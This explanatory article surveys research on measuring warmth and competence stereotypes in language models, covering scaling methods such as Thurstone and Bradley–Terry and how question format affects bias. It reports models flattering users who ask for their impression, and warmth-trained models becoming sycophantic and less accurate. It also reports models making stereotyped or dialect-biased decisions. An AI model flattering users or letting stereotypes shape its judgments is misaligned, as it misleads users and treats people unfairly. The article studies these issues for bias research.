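# Measuring warmth and competence stereotypes in language models and steering them

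## Warmth, competence and what it means to find a stereotype in a language model

A stereotype is a belief about what members of a social group are like, such as the belief that accountants are dull or that grandmothers are kind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of human text, which is full of such beliefs. Researchers have borrowed a theory from social psychology, the stereotype content model, to find out which stereotypes a language model has absorbed and how they relate to each other. Some also alter the language model's internal workings to see whether its descriptions of people change.

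### The stereotype content model

The psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy, Peter Glick and Jun Xu proposed the theory in 2002. It starts from two judgments that anyone has to make on meeting a stranger: whether the stranger means them well or ill (warmth), and whether the stranger can act on those intentions (competence). *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a 2007 review by Fiske, Cuddy and Glick, lists friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality under warmth, and intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy under competence. "Warmth" is therefore broader here than in ordinary speech, because it includes honesty as well as friendliness. Psychologists still dispute whether two dimensions are enough.

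The theory also traces judgments of warmth to perceived competition and judgments of competence to perceived status. People see a group as cold if its gains look like everyone else's losses, and as warm if it cooperates or at least doesn't compete. Across groups in the American, European and Asian samples that Fiske and colleagues review, the correlation between perceived competition and warmth averaged −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between status and competence averaged 0.94, so high that they regard the two as effectively identical. This is strange because the status questions concern prestigious jobs and economic success, which can come from luck or inheritance, while the competence questions concern personal traits. People seem to assume that those with high status deserve it. In experiments, American participants also inferred competence just from the status of an invented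 group, or from the price of a house whose occupants they had never seen.

The theory differed from older work, which treated prejudice as plain dislike, in its account of mixed stereotypes. People often judge a group to be high on one dimension and low on the other, although their ratings of individuals' warmth and competence tend to rise together, if only modestly. Crossing the two dimensions gives four quadrants, each with its own predicted emotion and treatment. The example groups below come from surveys in the United States.

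| Warmth | Competence | Predicted emotion | Example group | Predicted treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Admiration | Middle-class people | Help and association |
| Low | High | Envy | Rich people | Association, but also attack |
| High | Low | Pity | Older people | Help, but also neglect |
| Low | Low | Contempt | Homeless people | Attack and neglect |

Much of this pattern holds across countries. In all 19 nations that Fiske and colleagues had data for, respondents rated rich people as competent but cold, older people as warm but incompetent, and poor people as neither warm nor competent. The main exception was that respondents in Asian samples rated their own society's reference groups neutrally instead of admiring them, which the psychologists attributed to norms of modesty.

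In the last column of the table, warmth governs whether people actively help or attack a group, and competence governs whether they passively associate with it or neglect it. An institution for older people actively helps them but also cuts them off from everyone else. The treatment of envied groups is more volatile. Neighbours may shop for years at the stores of successful outsiders and then loot them when order collapses, as happened to Korean shopkeepers in the Los Angeles riots. In the American survey data, stereotypes predicted emotions, which in turn directly predicted behaviour.

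Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, use this chain to connect a model's stereotyped writing with harm in the world. The connection is plausible where people read the writing and come to share the stereotype. It does not justify assuming that a model will itself help, neglect or attack a group according to its quadrant. The survey data describe people, in whom an emotion links the stereotype to the behaviour, so how a model treats a group has to be measured separately.

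### How a language model turns a question into an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It starts from the text someone gives it, called the prompt, computes a score for every token that could come next, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

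The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, and A scores one point higher. The model answers A about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A answers approaches 100%. When researchers ask a model the same question repeatedly and count the answers, a low temperature therefore makes a slight leaning look like unanimity. A high temperature can make a model write things unrelated to the prompt. Ostrow and Lopez found this with LLaMA 2, so they kept it at 0.6 and ran their other two models at 0.9.

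The model computes the scores by passing the prompt through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, which each layer revises. Every layer contains multiple attention heads. For each token, an attention head computes how much to draw on each earlier token, then transfers information from those tokens in proportion. In a sentence that begins "The retired miner said he", a head might add information about the miner to the list for "he". The rest of the layer processes each token separately.

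Activations are the numbers these parts compute as the model processes a prompt. They vary with the prompt, whereas the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Reading or changing activations requires access to the weights, so independent researchers mostly study activations in models whose developers have published the weights, such as Meta's Llama series. With other models, they can study only the answers.

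### Knowing, asserting and acting

Saying that a language model "has" a stereotype may mean that the model has learned what people believe about a group, that it presents the belief as true when asked, or that the belief affects how it describes people or chooses between them. Psychologists have drawn a similar distinction in humans. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, found that people high and low in prejudice knew the cultural stereotype equally well. In Devine's account, the stereotype comes to mind automatically in both groups, but less prejudiced people hold it back.

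A model "knows" a stereotype if a suitable question or instrument can elicit it, whether or not the model understands it. Ostrow and Lopez asked three models from 2023 and 2024 how society views seven groups that differ in gender or sexual orientation, adding that they were not interested in personal beliefs. They asked 97 people the same kinds of question. The models' ranking of the groups agreed strongly with the human ranking on competence and moderately on warmth. A good sociologist would have given much the same answers, and we wouldn't call the sociologist prejudiced for it. This knowledge is also useful, because a model without it could hardly recognise a stereotype in somebody else's writing.

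Most developers have trained their models not to assert stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 questions that invited a stereotype but didn't include enough information to settle the answer. In 98% of cases, the model correctly replied that it could not tell. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when asked to write short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggest which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management, GPT-4 tended to choose Julia for the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes across eight models of that period and found that the models' decisions leaned the stereotypical way for 19 of them.

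Those models are now old, but newer ones still show the gap between asserting and acting. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), at the AI-testing company Giskard, report that recent models score near the maximum on the well-known bias tests, most of which require a model to recognise a stereotype. When the researchers let models write stories freely, every model associated groups with traits in ways that counted as harmful according to judgements from 247 human participants.

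Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to make discriminatory decisions when its word associations were more stereotypical. They had the model pair words with groups and then make a decision, and they scored how stereotypical the pairings were. Each one-unit rise in the score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, the two tasks were in the same prompt and had matching content, which makes a link between them more likely.

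Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested the tasks separately and found no reliable link between them. The study used Chilean surnames, some of which signal an elite background, and eight models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. To measure knowing, Abdullah X had each model divide 100 probability points among the schools and universities that a person with a given surname might have attended. In seven of the eight models, elite surnames received more points for high-status institutions than common surnames did, by as much as 62 points in Gemini. When a second version of the question let the models answer that a surname was not enough information, four declined every time, while Gemini still drew the inference for every elite surname. Finally, the models made decisions about students, job applicants, research fellows and people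 seeking legal aid, using profiles that were identical except for the name. In five models, including Gemini, the difference between elite and common names was reliably within a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few models.

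The two results are compatible because the tests supplied different amounts of evidence. Each of Abdullah X's profiles included four kinds of legitimate evidence about the candidate, and the main set specified how much weight to give each kind. Little besides gender distinguished Julia from Ben, and the question forced a choice between them. A stereotype can have the most influence when there is little other evidence. A test of whether a model acts on a stereotype therefore applies only to the kind of decision tested, and measuring whether the model knows the stereotype cannot replace that test.

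The distinction between knowing a stereotype and asserting it matters for both main methods in this field. The answer to a bare question such as "Which group is warmer?" could reflect either, because the question does not specify whose opinion the model should give. A stereotype that a researcher reads off a model's activations is, by itself, evidence only that the model knows the stereotype.

### Three things called warmth

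In the stereotype content model, warmth is a trait ascribed to social groups, as when a language model ranks nurses above lawyers on warmth. From here on, "warmth" has this meaning unless otherwise noted. Two related lines of research cite the same theory but use the word to mean something else.

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, studied the warmth a model ascribes to its user. They had three small models write messages in the voice of users with given traits, for example "friendly and meticulous", and then asked each model for its impression of the writer. When the question came from the supposed writer ("What is your impression of me?"), the models leaned heavily towards flattery, and their answers matched the intended warmth only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Asking about the author of a text in the third person raised the match to between 62%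 and 81%. A probe, a simple model trained to predict a property from activations, did better still, at 80% to 90%. Strictly speaking, the probe detects the style in which a model writes when told to sound friendly, and Deas and McKeown offer "impression" only as an analogy. But on pairs of texts with matching content, the probes predicted much lower competence, and slightly lower warmth, for those in African American Language than for those in the English of white Americans, so a model's impression of a user can include a group stereotype.

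The other line of research concerns the warmth of the model's own tone, rather than its beliefs about any group. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. They trained five models to write with more empathy and validation, and the rate of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap in error rates between the warm and original versions widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Training three of the models to write coldly did not cause a comparable rise in errors.

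The three senses are easy to confuse once researchers start changing a model. Suppose they push a model's activations in a direction labelled "warmth" and its description of a lawyer becomes kinder. The model may now attribute more warmth to lawyers specifically, or to everyone, or it may just be writing in a friendlier tone. Researchers can't tell which from a single description. They have to compare several groups and check whether the group gap, the difference in how the model treats or describes them, has changed along with the average.

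### The order of work

Researchers first ask the model to compare groups two at a time. They scale its choices to give each group a score for warmth and another for competence, and check that the scores hold when the wording or order changes. They then interpret the pattern, for instance by seeing whether the groups fall into the four quadrants. Next, they probe the model's activations for the same scale, steer the model by shifting its activations along that scale, and test how this affects its treatment of different groups and the rest of its behavior. *SCoUT* (Wu, Li and Xue, 2026) covers the process from pairwise questions to steering in a single study.

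## Choosing the groups, the wording and the form of the question

To measure a language model's stereotypes, a researcher has to choose the groups, the words that stand for warmth and competence, and the form of the question. *StereoMap* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) stayed close to the original surveys of people. It tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, asking each model to rate one group at a time from 1 to 5 and averaging the ratings over ten rounds. SCoUT, by Wu and colleagues, reused the list of groups but asked the model which of two groups was higher in warmth or competence.

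### The list of groups

Jeoung and colleagues took the list's 98 entries from earlier psychological surveys. The list contains occupations, ethnic and religious groups, social classes, age groups, sexual orientations, political camps and subcultures such as goths and hipsters. It also includes criminals, drug addicts and hackers. A few entries combine two identities, such as poor whites and Black professionals.

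A warmth or competence score doesn't mean the same thing for every group. Criminals have by definition broken the law, so a model that calls them untrustworthy is mostly reflecting the meaning of the word. The same goes for a model that calls doctors skilled. Nothing in the meaning of "Hispanics" implies any level of warmth or competence, so a low score there is much better evidence of a stereotype. If a list mixes both kinds of group, a model can appear to have a well-ordered set of stereotypes when much of the order comes from what the words mean.

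Researchers often standardise scores, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores typically lie from the mean. Including an extreme group also makes the standardised scores of the other groups closer together. Suppose a model rates four occupations 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 for warmth. The standard deviation is 0.22, so the coldest and warmest occupations are 2.7 standard deviations apart. Adding criminals, with a rating of 1.3, raises the standard deviation to 0.82. The same two occupations are then only 0.7 standard deviations apart, although the model's ratings of them haven't changed.

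The choice of groups may also have affected the results in StereoMap. Jeoung and colleagues sorted the groups into five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. With a short list from the 2002 survey, poor people fell into the lowest cluster for both GPT-3.5 and Bard. With the full list, the lowest cluster contained criminals, drug addicts and homeless people, and poor people moved into a higher one. The wording of the questions also changed, so the longer list may not be the only cause.

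The list counts some groups more than once. Gay people, homosexuals and lesbians have separate entries, as do poor people, lower-class people, unemployed people and welfare recipients, so views about sexuality and poverty weigh more heavily in any average or correlation. The list is also American, with entries for rednecks, preps and Ivy Leaguers. When Le Jeune and colleagues had models write stories, the harmful associations changed with the language of the prompt, and biases were stronger against groups that are prominent locally. Translating the American list directly would leave out many of those groups.

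A simple precaution is to report results within one kind of group, such as occupations or religions, as well as for the whole list.

### The words, and whose opinion they describe

Jeoung and colleagues used two sets of trait words and averaged the ratings within each dimension.

| | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| First set | Tolerant, warm, good-natured, sincere, friendly, well-intentioned, trustworthy | Competent, confident, independent, competitive, intelligent, capable, efficient, skilful |
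| Second set | Friendly, sociable, trustworthy, honest | Competent, skilled, confident, assertive |

The choice of traits matters because a group can rate high on one trait in a list and low on another. People may see politicians as sociable but dishonest, and averaging the two ratings hides this. Half of the second competence list concerns self-assurance, which a group can have without much ability. "Competitive" is an awkward word in the first list because the theory holds that groups seem colder when they appear to compete with everyone else. A competitive image could therefore raise a group's competence score and lower its warmth score.

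Bard's ratings changed along with the questions. With the first set of words and the short list, the cluster that included older people scored 4.18 on warmth and 3.49 on competence, in line with the usual stereotype. With the second set and the full list, the cluster that included older people scored 3.51 on warmth and 3.55 on competence, with no real difference between the two. That cluster also had many new members, so the wording can't explain all of the change.

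Both versions of the questionnaire included a statement that the researcher was interested only in how others view the group, not in the model's personal beliefs. This disclaimer comes from surveys of people, where it is meant to encourage honest answers, according to W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*. With a language model, it also clarifies that the question is about the model's knowledge of others' views, which "How warm are lawyers?" alone would leave unclear.

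The disclaimer did not prevent refusals. Bard hardly ever answered questions about poor Black people, whereas text-davinci-003 refused no more than about 5% of the time for any group. If a model refuses mainly on questions about the groups with the most sensitive stereotypes, the remaining answers can make its stereotypes look milder than they are.

The disclaimer also did not keep every model on the subject of reputation. When Jeoung and colleagues asked for the reasons behind ratings of economic success, the OpenAI models tended to mention the media and public opinion, but Bard tended to cite salary figures and the Census Bureau. Salary figures are evidence of what nurses earn, but they give little evidence of how people view them.

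A researcher can avoid choosing trait words by letting the model describe each group freely. Jeoung and colleagues also asked for five keywords per group, then looked them up in a dictionary that assigns words to dimensions. Even after they standardized the word forms, the dictionary covered only about three quarters of the keywords, and they left out the rest. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan derived the dimensions from the answers instead. They asked four models, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Llama 3, for the characteristics of 87 social categories and grouped the answers by meaning. This produced 14 dimensions, including some that a questionnaire about warmth and competence would miss. The answers also predicted how the models told stories about the same categories.

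### Direct rating or pairwise judgement

StereoMap's direct ratings reproduced much of the human pattern. On the full list, all three models placed rich people, lawyers and CEOs in clusters that were more competent than warm, and homeless people in a cluster low on both. The emotion ratings fitted less well. Pity was highest for the cluster low on both dimensions, while the theory predicts it for groups that seem warm but incompetent.

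Direct rating can recover the broad outline of a stereotype, but it is coarse. When Wu and colleagues compared it with pairwise judgement, direct rating gave over a third of all groups exactly the same warmth score, and no later analysis can separate groups with identical scores. Pairwise judgement avoids most of these ties because the model has to choose.

Wu and colleagues also argue that their fitted scores are better because they cover a wider range. For warmth, the fitted scores ran from −2.53 to 2.17, a range of 4.70, and the direct ratings ran from −2.0 to 1.67, a range of 3.67. These ranges are in different units, because Wu and colleagues had standardised the fitted scores to a standard deviation of 1, while the direct ratings had a standard deviation of 0.708. Dividing 3.67 by 0.708 gives about 5.2, so the direct ratings have the wider range once both are standardised. A wider range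 isn't evidence for either method, though, since a single extreme group can determine it and stretching a scale adds no information.

The ties are a better argument, but not a conclusive one, because a forced choice will separate any two groups, including two that the model treats as equal. The extra detail may therefore be noise, and researchers have to compare the scores with evidence from outside the model to find out.

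Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, compared ratings with pairwise judgements on political texts rather than social groups. They had five models from the Llama and Qwen families judge how much fear people expressed in survey answers about immigration, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress grandstanded in hearings. They used scores fitted to human annotators' pairwise choices as the reference. When the models rated texts one at a time from 1 to 9, the ratings clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise judgements agreed better with the human reference than these plain ratings did.

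However, a small correction to direct rating removed the advantage. Instead of taking the model's single most likely answer, Licht and colleagues averaged all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one:

score = Σₖ k · P(k) / Σₖ P(k), where k runs over the ratings 1 to 9

Suppose a model gives one group a rating of 3 with a probability of 30%, 4 with 60% and 5 with 10%. It gives another group a rating of 3 with a probability of 10%, 4 with 60% and 5 with 30%. The probability-weighted scores are 3.8 and 4.2, but the most likely rating is 4 for both groups, so recording only that rating loses the difference.

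With this correction, direct rating ordered the texts at least as well as pairwise judgement in most tests. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen model, with five examples in the prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the model put the texts in the same order as the human reference.

| Task | Weighted direct rating | Pairwise judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
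| Negativity of advertisements | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

On immigration and grandstanding, the same model's pairwise scores were closer to the reference values, even though they ranked the texts slightly less accurately. This matters to anyone who wants to know how far apart two groups are, not just which is higher. But the reference values also came from pairwise choices, which may have favoured the pairwise scores.

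The correction doesn't always work. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, there is little to average, which is why Llama 3.3 70B's ratings stayed bunched. Researchers also need access to the probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for over 90% of texts these left out at least one possible rating. It's also uncertain whether the result holds for stereotypes, because a group's name, unlike the text of a campaign advertisement, doesn't contain the evidence for its own rating.

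### When comparison enlarges the difference

Direct rating and pairwise judgement may differ in more than how finely they measure a stereotype. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that the size of the bias can also depend on whether items are presented separately or together.

The study used 2,019 tweets in African American Vernacular English, each paired with a version that annotators had rewritten in Standard American English with the same meaning. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model that the study calls GPT-4.0-mini rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The traits formed six opposed pairs: intelligence and stupidity, sophistication and unsophistication, articulation and incoherence, determination and laziness, politeness and rudeness, and calmness and aggression. The first four pairs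 are close to competence and the last two to warmth. In one condition, the model saw and rated a single tweet. In the other, it saw both versions and rated each, and it could give them equal ratings.

Kondapally and colleagues measured the gap with Cohen's d, which divides the mean difference between the two versions' ratings by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. They also computed the average size of the differences regardless of direction, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in a mean.

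When the models were given one tweet at a time, they already favoured the standard versions on almost every trait. The effects were mostly small to medium. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were below 0.5 on three quarters of the traits, and the effect on determination was below 0.2 in all three models. The effect on articulation was one of the largest, at about 0.6 to 0.7.

The gaps generally grew in side-by-side comparisons. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 51.78% on average, and the number of traits on which they exceeded 0.5 went from eight to eleven, leaving only determination below. Llama-3.1-8B's gaps widened for almost all traits. GPT-4.0-mini's effect sizes grew in most cases, and its absolute differences grew for every trait. Additional Llama variants showed bias in the same direction, but their side-by-side effects were weaker than Llama-3.1-8B's, and comparison did not consistently enlarge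 them.

Kondapally and colleagues suggest that comparison makes subtle differences more salient. If so, the bias was already present in the separate ratings, which were too coarse to show it. Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities offer some support for this. When rating single tweets, the model gave the two versions similar ratings for intelligence, but it put more probability on low ratings for the African American English version. Comparison may also change the task by implying that there is a difference to find. Two tweets with the same meaning differ in little except dialect, so the model has little else on which to base its answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Under either one, a model that compares applicants may treat someone who writes in African American English worse than a model that scores each application alone.

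At least for DeepSeek-V3, naming the dialects in the prompt reduced bias when the model rated single tweets but increased it when the model rated tweets side by side. An audit that used only single tweets would have concluded that naming the dialect makes the model less biased.

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower task. They trained it to give both versions the rating it had originally given the standard version on its own. When the model rated single tweets afterwards, the effect sizes fell for about half of the traits and rose for others. The study is inconsistent about which traits improved. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the effect sizes fell for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and rose for the other eight, although these changes were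 generally smaller.

The training examples had all come from separate ratings. The benefit was already uneven, and it did not carry over reliably to comparisons. Telling the model to be fair reduced the bias in comparisons and for several traits in separate ratings, but the results depended heavily on the wording and varied from run to run. A developer who tests a remedy with only one form of question can easily approve a remedy that fails or does harm with the other form.

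### Contrasting the attribute as well as the group

Comparing two groups on one trait can also get the direction of the bias wrong. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a common test that doesn't require the model to answer a question. Researchers compute the probability the model assigns to a phrase such as "are good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls", and take the difference as the bias. They use the logarithm of the probability, averaged over the tokens in the phrase, so a number closer to zero means a more probable phrase.

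For Llama-3.1-8B, the value was −3.15 after "Boys" and −2.82 after "Girls", a difference of −0.33, which suggests that the model associates girls with being good at maths. But for "are bad at math", the values were −3.26 and −2.78, a difference of −0.48, which suggests that it also associates girls with being bad at maths. The model evidently gave both phrases a higher probability after "Girls", regardless of their meaning.

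Stepanova and colleagues remove this general preference by subtracting the second difference from the first:

bias = (good after boys − good after girls) − (bad after boys − bad after girls)

Here that gives −0.33 − (−0.48) = 0.15. The sign has flipped, so the model now shows a slight association between boys and being good at maths. Across nine model configurations and four languages, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes also produced a preference for the same group on both an attribute and its opposite.

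Pairwise judgements of warmth are open to the same error. If a model picks nurses over lawyers when asked which group is warmer, it should pick lawyers when asked which is colder. If it picks nurses both times, it may just favour the word "nurses". Swapping the order of the options won't reveal a preference for a name, so the researcher also has to ask about the opposite trait. The dialect study's opposed traits offer some protection of this kind. The models gave the African American versions lower ratings for intelligence and higher ratings for stupidity, so they weren't just giving one dialect low numbers.

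### Matching the form to the use

Pairwise judgement suits a researcher who wants a detailed ordering of groups and doesn't have the model's probabilities. It takes many questions, since 98 groups make 4,753 pairs, or 9,506 questions for each dimension if the researcher asks about every pair in both orders. Where the probabilities are available and not too concentrated, weighted direct rating needs only 98 questions for each dimension and may order the groups just as well. It makes sense to try both on a sample before asking about all the pairs.

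Pairwise judgements can't measure the average warmth a model attributes to groups. If that warmth rose by the same amount for every group, the model's choices between them would stay the same. Detecting such a shift requires direct ratings or descriptions.

Free description is better for learning what a model associates with a group before anyone suggests a trait. It can also reveal stereotypes that direct questions miss, as the stories collected by Le Jeune and colleagues did. However, free text is harder to score, and a group's warmth may not come up.

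Answers to some questions can be checked against facts. Khanna, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Picturing Perceptions*, showed pairs of faces to GPT-5 and to 283 American adults, asked which person was likely to earn more, and compared the choices with official earnings data. GPT-5 underestimated the earnings of every group of women, and its biases were stronger than those of the human participants. This design can distinguish answers that reflect a real inequality from answers that exaggerate it. There are no official statistics on how warm a group is, so a study of warmth can at most compare a model's ratings with people's.

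A test that estimates bias in a particular system should present people the way that system does. If an employer's system scores one job application at a time, the test should use separate ratings. If it picks the best of several applicants, the test should present them side by side, because separate ratings could miss much of the bias.

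## Turning pairwise choices into a scale

To turn thousands of answers such as "nurses, not lawyers" into a score for each group, researchers use a method that the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published in 1927 for human judgements. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues applied it to language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and gave a score to each of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. Wu and colleagues adopted the method for SCoUT, but used it to compare social groups on warmth or competence. They kept the word "utility" for the fitted score, although a high warmth score doesn't mean that the model likes a group or wants anything for it.

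The researcher asks the model about each pair of groups in both orders, repeats the question, and computes how often each group wins. The researcher then fits scores to those shares, tests the scores on pairs left out of the fitting, and standardises the scores.

### Counting the answers

For SCoUT, Wu and colleagues collected ten answers per pair at a temperature of 1, with the groups presented in both orders. The choice share for a pair is the number of answers that pick group i over group j, divided by ten. This share is coarse, because even if a model is equally likely to pick either group, ten answers will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. The fitting compensates by pooling answers across pairs, as each of the 98 groups appears in 97 pairs and so in 970 answers.

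Asking about each pair in both orders corrects for position bias. In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it picked whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both. They conclude that when a model has to choose, always picking the first option indicates indifference. Averaging the two orders counts such answers as a 50% share for each option, and across many models this made the fitted scores much better at predicting held-out choices.

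Averaging the two orders understates a mild preference, though, if the model also has a strong position bias. Suppose that a model would pick nurses over teachers 62% of the time if position had no effect, and that being named first adds three points to an option's token score. Nurses then win 97% of the time when named first and 8% when named second. The average is 52%, so most of the preference is lost. Averaging the score differences before converting them to probabilities would recover the 62%, but this requires access to the model's probabilities.

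Researchers who can read a model's token probabilities don't need to repeat a question when the model answers in a single token. Asking ten times at a temperature of 1 only estimates a probability that the model has already computed. Licht and colleagues read the probabilities of the two answers directly, once in each order, and averaged them. Repetition is still needed when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning differs from one run to the next.

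### From shares to distances

In Thurstone's account, a person who compares two groups has a momentary impression of each and picks the one that seems higher. These impressions vary between occasions around a typical value, which is the group's score. Using the method on a language model requires only that the model's choices vary roughly as this account predicts, not that the model has impressions.

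If the impressions vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability of choosing group i over group j is

P(i over j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

Here uᵢ is the score of group i and σᵢ is how much impressions of it vary. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Choices become more one-sided as the difference in scores grows relative to the variation in impressions.

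Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, describe the simplest and most popular version, which assumes the same noise for every item and sets the whole square root to 1. Inverting the formula then gives the distance between two groups as Φ⁻¹ of the choice share.

Suppose a model picks nurses as warmer than teachers in 84% of answers, and teachers as warmer than lawyers in 69%. The distances are Φ⁻¹(0.84), about 1.0, and Φ⁻¹(0.69), about 0.5. Putting lawyers at 0 places teachers at 0.5 and nurses at 1.5. The model should therefore pick nurses as warmer than lawyers in Φ(1.5), or 93%, of answers. Asking it to compare nurses and lawyers directly would test this prediction.

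Now suppose the researcher asks the model to compare nurses with lawyers, and it picks nurses only 60% of the time. Taken alone, that share implies a distance of 0.25 instead of 1.5. The mismatch could be due to chance. With ten answers per pair, all three shares are so uncertain that a mismatch this large would arise about one time in ten. With 100 answers per pair, it would almost never happen by chance, and the researcher would have to conclude that the three groups don't lie on a single line. The model's choices might, for example, depend on patience when it compares nurses with teachers and on honesty when it compares nurses with lawyers.

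No set of scores can produce this pattern exactly. If all groups have equal noise, nurses must beat lawyers at least as often as they beat teachers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this property strong stochastic transitivity. Letting each group have its own noise loosens the requirement, but the third share still can't be lower than both of the others. A fitting procedure will return scores anyway. The least-squares method in Tsukida and Gupta's tutorial spreads the disagreement over all three pairs and gives the following compromise.

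| Pair | Observed share | Share implied by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses over teachers | 84% | 72% |
| Teachers over lawyers | 69% | 53% |
| Nurses over lawyers | 60% | 75% |

The scores are wrong by 12 to 16 percentage points on every pair, yet they name the right winner each time.

### Fitting all the groups at once

With 98 groups, 4,753 choice shares have to be summarised by 98 scores, and they will never agree perfectly. Wu and colleagues choose the scores and noise levels that make the observed shares most probable, by maximising the likelihood

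L = ∏ᵢ<ⱼ pᵢⱼ^p̂ᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)^(1 − p̂ᵢⱼ)

where p̂ᵢⱼ is the observed share for a pair and pᵢⱼ is the probability from Thurstone's formula. Each pair contributes one factor, which is largest when the prediction equals the observed share. For an observed share of 84%, the factor is 0.64 if the prediction is also 84%, 0.56 if it is 60%, and 0.47 if it is 99%. An overconfident prediction can therefore cost more than a vague one. A computer program starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them until L stops rising.

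Tsukida and Gupta show that this problem is convex when the noise is the same for every item, so the program can't get stuck on a second-best answer. Their proof doesn't cover the version that Wu and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues use, in which every item has its own noise level. That version can handle a group for which the model's choices are inconsistent across all comparisons, but it requires estimating twice as many numbers.

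The main alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which Licht and colleagues used for their political texts. Fang and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

P(i over j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

Under this model, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. In the example, nurses beat teachers at odds of 5.25 to 1 and teachers beat lawyers at 2.2 to 1, so nurses should beat lawyers at 11.7 to 1, or 92% of the time. Thurstone's model gave 93%. Tsukida and Gupta find that the two models produce very similar results and differ mostly at shares close to 0% or 100%. The choice between them rarely matters for a study of stereotypes, but their raw scores are in different units, so the distance between nurses and teachers is 1.0 in Thurstone's model and 1.7 in Bradley and Terry's.

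### The missing zero and the missing unit

Adding 5 to every group's score doesn't change the differences between scores, so the predicted choices stay the same. Doubling all the scores and all the noise levels also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The researcher therefore has to choose the scale's zero point and unit, because the data don't determine either. Tsukida and Gupta compare this to temperature in Fahrenheit and Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

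Wu and colleagues fix both by standardising the scores on each dimension to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A warmth score of 0 then means that a group is average for this list, not that it is neither warm nor cold. If a group's score falls after someone retrains or steers the model, the model may have started treating that group as colder or the others as warmer.

Wu and colleagues also say that standardising makes scores directly comparable across models. This is true of a group's relative position, but standardising hides how strongly each model distinguishes the groups. Suppose a second model's choices are close to chance, and it picks nurses over teachers 54% of the time, teachers over lawyers 52% and nurses over lawyers 56%. Its distances are a tenth of those in the first example, but the two models have identical scores after standardising.

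A separate statistic can preserve this information, such as the decisiveness measure that Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) use in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first item. It is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 1 if every choice is unanimous. For the three occupations it is 0.64 in the first model and 0.08 in the second. Nutter and colleagues were studying whether training a finished model on invented documents damages its preferences. After this training, the decisiveness of Qwen3-14B over a fixed set of 500 items fell from 0.65 to 0.33 on average, which standardised scores could not have shown.

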